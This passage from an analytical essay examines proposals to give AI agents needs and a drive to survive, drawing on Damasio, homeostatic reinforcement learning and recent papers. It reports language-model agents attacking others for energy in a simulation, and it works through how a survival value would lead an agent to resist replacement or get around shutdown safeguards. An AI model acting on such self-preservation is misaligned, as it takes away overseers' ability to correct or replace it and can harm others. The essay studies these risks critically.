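The fraud agent can still make ordinary mistakes in pursuing its ends. If it sends an invoice to the wrong address, it fails by the standards of its job. As with the madman and his button, whether it has any reason to correct the address depends on whether reasons come from desires or from what is valuable.

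A role can also be bad because nobody could perform it well. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car's system alerted the driver, whose job was to take over when necessary, only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers of AI agents could be tempted to shift legal liability to users in a similar way, by asking them to approve a plan at the last second. If the investment assistant gave its client one second to approve each trade, she would be formally responsible for decisions she had no time to examine.

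Bad roles are harder to spot when they resemble good ones. Suppose the investment firm tells the assistant to recommend a fund that charges 2 per cent a year when an equally safe one charges 0.5 per cent. The firm may see the assistant as a salesperson, who does well if the client buys the expensive fund. But the client thinks it is her adviser, and an adviser who recommended that fund would fail her. She could reasonably reject an arrangement in which the assistant sells to her while appearing to advise her, so it should either recommend the cheaper fund or tell her that it is selling.

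## Should artificial agents be given needs?

The investment assistant's caution comes from its client's needs, but some researchers want to build machines with needs of their own. They argue that if a machine could fail to survive, its choices would matter to the machine, as the bird's choices matter to the bird. Some also expect such a machine to choose better and treat people better.

### Patients who could reason but not decide

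Much of the inspiration for these proposals comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes to a tumour and the surgery to remove it. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, and he could list sensible ways to handle social problems. But he couldn't organise his working day, lost his savings in a bad business venture and went through two divorces. He described all this without any sign of distress.

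Damasio explained such cases with the somatic marker hypothesis. When an option has turned out badly before, thinking about it again brings back some of the bodily reaction to the bad result, such as a tightening in the gut. This feeling steers the person away from the option before they start calculating. Damasio thought that this process relies on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Someone with damage there could still reason about options, but none of them would feel worse than the others.

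In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa tested such patients with a card game. Each player starts with $2,000 of play money and draws cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card and two pay $50, but some cards also carry fines. For every ten cards, the fines total $1,250 in a high-paying deck and $250 in a low-paying one, so players lose $250 on the high-paying deck and gain $250 on the low-paying one. Healthy players gradually moved to the low-paying decks, while the patients kept going back to the high-paying ones.

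In 1997 the researchers reported that healthy players began to sweat slightly when about to draw from a bad deck, even before they could say which decks were bad. The patients showed no such response. Some of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

Later experiments weakened this evidence. Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players in more detail and found that those who chose well usually knew which decks were better. Another group rearranged the payments so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players then sweated more before drawing from the good decks, which suggests that sweating is a response to the size of the stakes rather than a warning. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah noticed that the bad decks look best at first because their fines come later, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When they moved the fines to the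 start, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people.

People whose spinal injuries block much of the feedback from their bodies also play the game normally. Damasio allowed for this by proposing that the brain can imitate a bodily state without signals from the body. This makes the hypothesis harder to test, and it no longer implies that decisions require a living body's signals.

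Emotion was probably involved in the patients' difficulties in daily life, but the hypothesis is about how human brains narrow down their options. The billing agent can drop an approach after it fails several tests, and a chess program can discard a losing line of play, without any bodily feeling.

### Machines that can come to harm

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, object that people who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals don't ask whose goals they are. They propose machines that regulate their own condition, as a body regulates its temperature, with self-preservation as an overall goal. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, gives the example of a robot without this goal, which might recognise threatening dogs 99 per cent of the time and still do nothing to avoid a bite.

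A bite would do little damage to most robots. Man and Damasio therefore recommend building them from soft materials with embedded sensors, so that a robot could detect a cut in its skin and repair it. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes their hope that goals and values would be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed".

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested a small version of the idea on a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 lower the network's learning rate, which controls how much it changes after each example, and digits from 5 to 9 raise the rate. After every hundred images, the program decides whether to "ingest" the current digit, based on whether the network would classify recent images better with the changed rate. If the network misreads a digit, it may choose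 the wrong rate and become worse at reading the next ones.

The researchers then repeatedly swapped labels, for example by calling every nine a "zero" and every zero a "nine". A network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the vulnerable one when no labels were swapped. When labels were swapped every hundred images, the fixed-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the vulnerable network kept improving.

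This shows that adjusting the learning rate helps when the world changes quickly, but it is weak evidence that vulnerability helps. A programmer could have the network try higher and lower rates without ingesting digits. The digits only limit which change in the rate is available. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their network with the usual methods of adjusting learning rates.

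### Turning a need into a reward

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a more general way to connect needs with choice. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer decides what earns a reward. In their theory, the reward comes from the state of the body. Each internal variable $h_i$, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a set point $h_i^*$, its ideal value. The agent's drive is its distance from the set points:

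$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n}$$

Here $H$ stands for all the variables together, and $m$ and $n$ determine how sharply drive rises with distance. The reward for an outcome is how much it reduces drive.

Suppose an agent has one variable, energy, with a set point of 100, and let $n$ be 4 and $m$ be 2. Drive is then the square of the shortfall. When energy is at 80, a meal that adds 5 units reduces the shortfall from 20 to 15, so the reward is 400 − 225 = 175. At 90, the same meal reduces the shortfall from 10 to 5, so the reward is 100 − 25 = 75. The reward is larger at the lower energy level because $n$ is larger than $m$. If $n$ and $m$ were equal, the reward would be 5 in both cases.

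The formula also makes the agent cautious. At 90, a guaranteed meal of 5 units is worth 75, while an even chance of 10 units or nothing is worth an average of 50, because 10 units are worth 100 and nothing is worth 0. The formula also penalizes overeating, since a meal of 30 units would take the agent to 120 and earn a reward of −300.

Needs can also compete. Suppose the agent at 90 is also 20 units short of water. Its drive is $\sqrt{10^4 + 20^4}$, or about 412, and the 5-unit meal brings this down to about 401. The meal that was worth 75 is now worth about 12, so the agent should look for water.

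Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises its total discounted reward also minimises its total discounted drive, and so keeps its body as stable as it can. If time passes in steps and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the reason takes one line:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D_t$$

The left side is total reward. The agent can't change its starting drive $D_0$, so it can increase its total reward only by lowering its later drives, and drives in the near future count most.

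The result requires $\gamma$ to be less than 1. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, whatever happens in between. An agent that fell from 90 to 20 and climbed back would score the same as one that stayed at 90, although the first nearly starved. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount the future to stay stable. But that conclusion depends on treating reward as a *change* in drive. An agent rewarded at every step for being close to its set point could avoid the dangerous drop without discounting.

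The theory explains some behaviour that simpler accounts of need do not. In one experiment, animals received the same signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. When the signal came without the alcohol, their temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm up in advance. An agent that learns which actions keep its future drive low would do the same, unlike a thermostat that reacts only to cold.

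Keramati and Gutkin describe their result as a physiological basis for the rationality of seeking reward. The result shows that two aims coincide, but not that either is worth having. The theorem would still apply if someone moved the set point to 40 and the agent starved itself to reach it. The agent's caution also comes entirely from the shape of the drive function. A developer could make the billing agent equally cautious, without giving it anything like hunger, by penalizing it in proportion to the square of the number of wrong bills.

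### Three needs in a virtual world

*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated agent that has to satisfy three competing needs to stay "alive". The agent can't observe its simulated body or surroundings directly, so it infers from limited signals which need is most pressing and which plan is most likely to satisfy it. While it carries out the plan, it keeps adjusting its confidence that the plan is working. Solms and colleagues think that in a system like this, changes in confidence about survival could be feelings.

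They argue that an agent shouldn't simply add its needs together. An animal in a burning building might be at 8 out of 10 for both overheating and suffocation. If it tried only to reduce the total of 16, it could move away from the flames, halve the total and still suffocate. This is a good argument against a simple sum, but their agent still has to compare plans by a single measure. Even with several needs, it must therefore weigh one thing against another, as the completeness axiom requires.

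Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would return to a place where it had received signals associated with meeting a need, even after those signals had become misleading. Zebrafish similarly return to places where they have received cocaine, which doesn't nourish them. Many scientists take this behaviour in animals as evidence of feeling. Solms and colleagues report no results from this test of their agent, and say that passing it wouldn't settle whether the agent has feelings, because that depends on the mechanism behind the behaviour.

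*Energentic Intelligence* (Karagoz, 2025) gives a more practical reason for giving agents needs, which is that some machines will have to work without a reliable power supply. It proposes agents whose central objective is to keep functioning as energy and temperature vary. They collect energy, control their own heat and adjust how much they compute. In a simulation, the agents behaved stably and took account of their limited resources without outside supervision.

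### Is a simulated need a need?

A sceptic can object that the needs of all these agents are just goals assigned by their designers, who chose the set points, wrote the formula for drive and decided what would count as death. Renaming "energy" as "points" would turn the same program into a game. Man and colleagues make this objection to earlier work, in which designers programmed a system to keep certain numbers within a range and labelled them "homeostatic".

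Solms and colleagues reply that natural selection shaped our needs too. Addiction in humans also involves a hijacked reward signal, and we don't conclude from this that addicts feel nothing. Solms and colleagues are right that a need can come from outside and still count, since the bird didn't choose to need food either. It is harder to say what depends on meeting the need once the agent has it.

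If a programmer deletes the line of code that ends the simulation when energy reaches zero, the simulated agent carries on with no energy. Nobody can do this for the bird, because its body is made from its food and runs on it. The vulnerable digit reader is a little closer to the bird, since a bad choice damages its ability to learn. But its network stays intact, and a programmer can reset the learning rate.

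A robot that has to find its own electricity depends on it physically, and changing the robot's goals can't remove that dependence. But the robot would still be like the electricity control centre discussed earlier, which stops without power and stays intact. Under Sims's stricter standard, a machine with concerns of its own would have to use the energy it gathers to maintain and produce itself, at least to some degree. It would also need surfaces that carry information about their own condition as well as about the world, and parts that depend on the survival of the whole. Current self-replicating robots don't meet this standard because they assemble parts that someone else supplies. Sims suggests starting with robots powered by living microbes, though it would then be unclear whether the needs belonged to the robot or to the microbes.

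By this standard, the simulated agents have assigned goals that resemble needs. That may be enough for an engineer, because the goals can produce caution, satiety and changing priorities. It isn't enough for someone who holds the organism-centred view and wants the agent's success to be good for the agent itself.

Even a real need wouldn't make the agent's other goals its own. Suppose the billing agent could survive only on electricity that it earned by correcting bills. Its need would give it a reason to do whatever kept the electricity coming. If the company checked only a few bills, the agent might need to correct only those. People who work for wages can be in the same position, but many of them also care about their customers.

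### From mortality to care

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) argues that needs could lead machines to care about others. The agents it describes are vulnerable, because the world can damage their ability to sense, act and think, and mortal, because some damage is permanent. Such an agent has to keep itself going over a long and unpredictable future, so it should seek what the paper calls empowerment, which is roughly how much its actions can influence what happens later. In the simplest case, an agent that can reach eight different situations has more empowerment than one that can reach two, and a dead agent has none.

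Other agents can expand or limit a mortal agent's options, so it often has reason to keep them safe and capable. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that an agent may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself, because it predicts their behaviour much as it predicts its own. They also expect mortal agents to be wary of drastic actions once those agents have learned that some losses are irreversible.

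People who most need care often have the least to offer, which weakens this argument. Christov-Moore and colleagues mention care for the elderly as a possible use for such machines. A frail person who can't leave bed may do little to widen a robot's future options, and looking after her uses energy. If the robot cares about people only because they are useful, it has less reason to look after her than to look after a mechanic who could repair it.

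*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tested a related idea with two simulated agents. One, the Possessor, can eat food or pass it to the other, the Partner, which can't get food for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, high energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low, and only food can restore it. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

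The Possessor rarely shared when its drive depended only on its own energy, even though the Partner's starvation would end the run for both of them. Letting it observe the Partner's energy made little difference. It learned to share when the researchers added the Partner's drive to its own:

$$D = D_{\text{Possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{Partner}}$$

In this experiment, drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Suppose the Possessor is well fed and the Partner is not. Passing the food exposes the Possessor to a 10 per cent chance of hunger, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. Without the added term, the Possessor gets nothing in return. The term makes feeding the Partner reduce the Possessor's own drive by half of 2.94, or 1.47, so sharing is clearly better.

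The agents that shared did so because the researchers had built the Partner's welfare into their goal. Having needs of their own wasn't enough to make them share, and it may not have been necessary. An agent with no needs could have the Partner's drive as its only concern, and would then have no reason to keep any food for itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this experiment in support of their view. It does support linking one agent's goals to another's welfare, but it counts against the hope that care will follow from vulnerability alone.

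Man and Damasio recognised this in 2019. According to Science News, they thought robots with feelings would be safe provided they also had empathy, through an "obligatory link" between their own feelings and other people's. But robots may find it difficult to read people's feelings. In a further experiment, Yoshida and Man's agents learned to infer a partner's state from its expression by studying how their own states produced expressions. This worked because both agents produced expressions in exactly the same way, which a robot and a person would not.

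### A drive to survive

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist being shut down or corrected. They answer that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that people and machines would understand each other better if both were vulnerable. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They regard self-preservation in powerful AI as a central danger, since an agent trying to survive would have reason to stop people from switching it off. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate the probability of answers to questions, without pursuing goals in the world.

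The billing agent, with its 0.9 chance of completing the repair, had reason to step aside for a replacement with a 0.95 chance. If the agent also values its own survival at $v$, on a scale where a completed repair is worth 1, then staying on is worth $0.9 + v$, and the agent should resist replacement if $v$ is more than 0.05. Even a weak need could turn a cooperative agent into an obstructive one, and the need would remain after the repair was finished.

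Shared vulnerability is a poor safeguard against this. People are vulnerable and mortal and understand each other fairly well, but they still fight over food and land. Safety depends most on what agents do when there isn't enough for everyone, and cooperation is less attractive then.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language-model agents in a simulated world where each action used energy and an agent died when its energy ran out. The prompts described the world and the available actions but didn't tell the agents to survive. In one test, two agents began side by side with little energy and no source of more. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, and two Gemini models did so in half. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials.

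In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but complied only a third of the time when it led through lethal poison. Three other models always complied despite the poison.

These are older models, and judging by the percentages, each condition had only about six trials. The energy was only a number in a text, so the models lost nothing when it reached zero. When the researchers described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent, though one of the Gemini models still attacked half the time. The models may have been acting out the kind of story that the prompt suggested. But an agent with real tools could do real damage by acting out a struggle for survival, even if it had no genuine need to survive.

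*Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025) argues that machines that maintain themselves are a nearer danger than superintelligence. Bacteria kill many people without intelligence, because they gather energy and reproduce. Hossaini recommends engineering standards that would bar machines from harvesting energy directly from their environment, and audits of energy use to detect machines that had begun to do so. These standards would prohibit the kind of agent that Karagoz wants to build. They might also prohibit a harmless solar-powered weather station, so they would need to distinguish collecting energy from using it to spread.

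*Artificial Id* (2026) proposes a compromise that separates an agent's drive from its reasoning and places both within a lasting boundary meant to keep the agent's behaviour beneficial to its user. The accompanying experiment tests only a minimal drive. It doesn't test whether the boundary would hold, which is the part that matters for safety.

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, wants to remove the drive altogether. Mao considers self-preservation the root of many alignment problems and proposes agents that place no value on their own existence. If two situations $s$ and $s'$ differ only in whether the agent is running, the agent's utility $U$ should differ only as much as its success $G$ at its goal:

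$$U(s) - U(s') = G(s) - G(s')$$

This sets $v$ to zero for the billing agent, which would then accept the better replacement. But it would still have a reason to avoid shutdown if nobody else could do the repair. Mao accepts that an indifferent agent might resist a shutdown that would harm its goal. One proposed remedy is to bar the agent from considering its own existence when planning. Mao admits that a capable agent could get around this by planning for "task continuity" instead. Thornley's neutral agents, described earlier, go further because they won't give up anything to change how long they run.

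Mao also trained a small language model on 500 invented texts that expressed acceptance of an ending. Afterwards, when the model described itself, it referred less to its future and expressed less attachment to its goals. Training on texts with the opposite message didn't reproduce the overall pattern. The experiment shows that training can change how a model writes about itself, but not that the model became indifferent. As Mao points out, a model could write calmly about being replaced and still act to prevent it.

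The case for giving agents needs is strongest for machines that have to look after themselves far from help. But even such a robot can recharge because it has a survey to finish, and let its battery run down when the survey is over. Designers can also make an agent cautious, or make another's welfare part of its goal, without making it want to survive. If Solms and colleagues are right about feelings, an agent that failed to meet its needs would be in distress, and its makers would have created something they could hurt. Giving the billing agent a need to survive would add these risks without making its bills more accurate.
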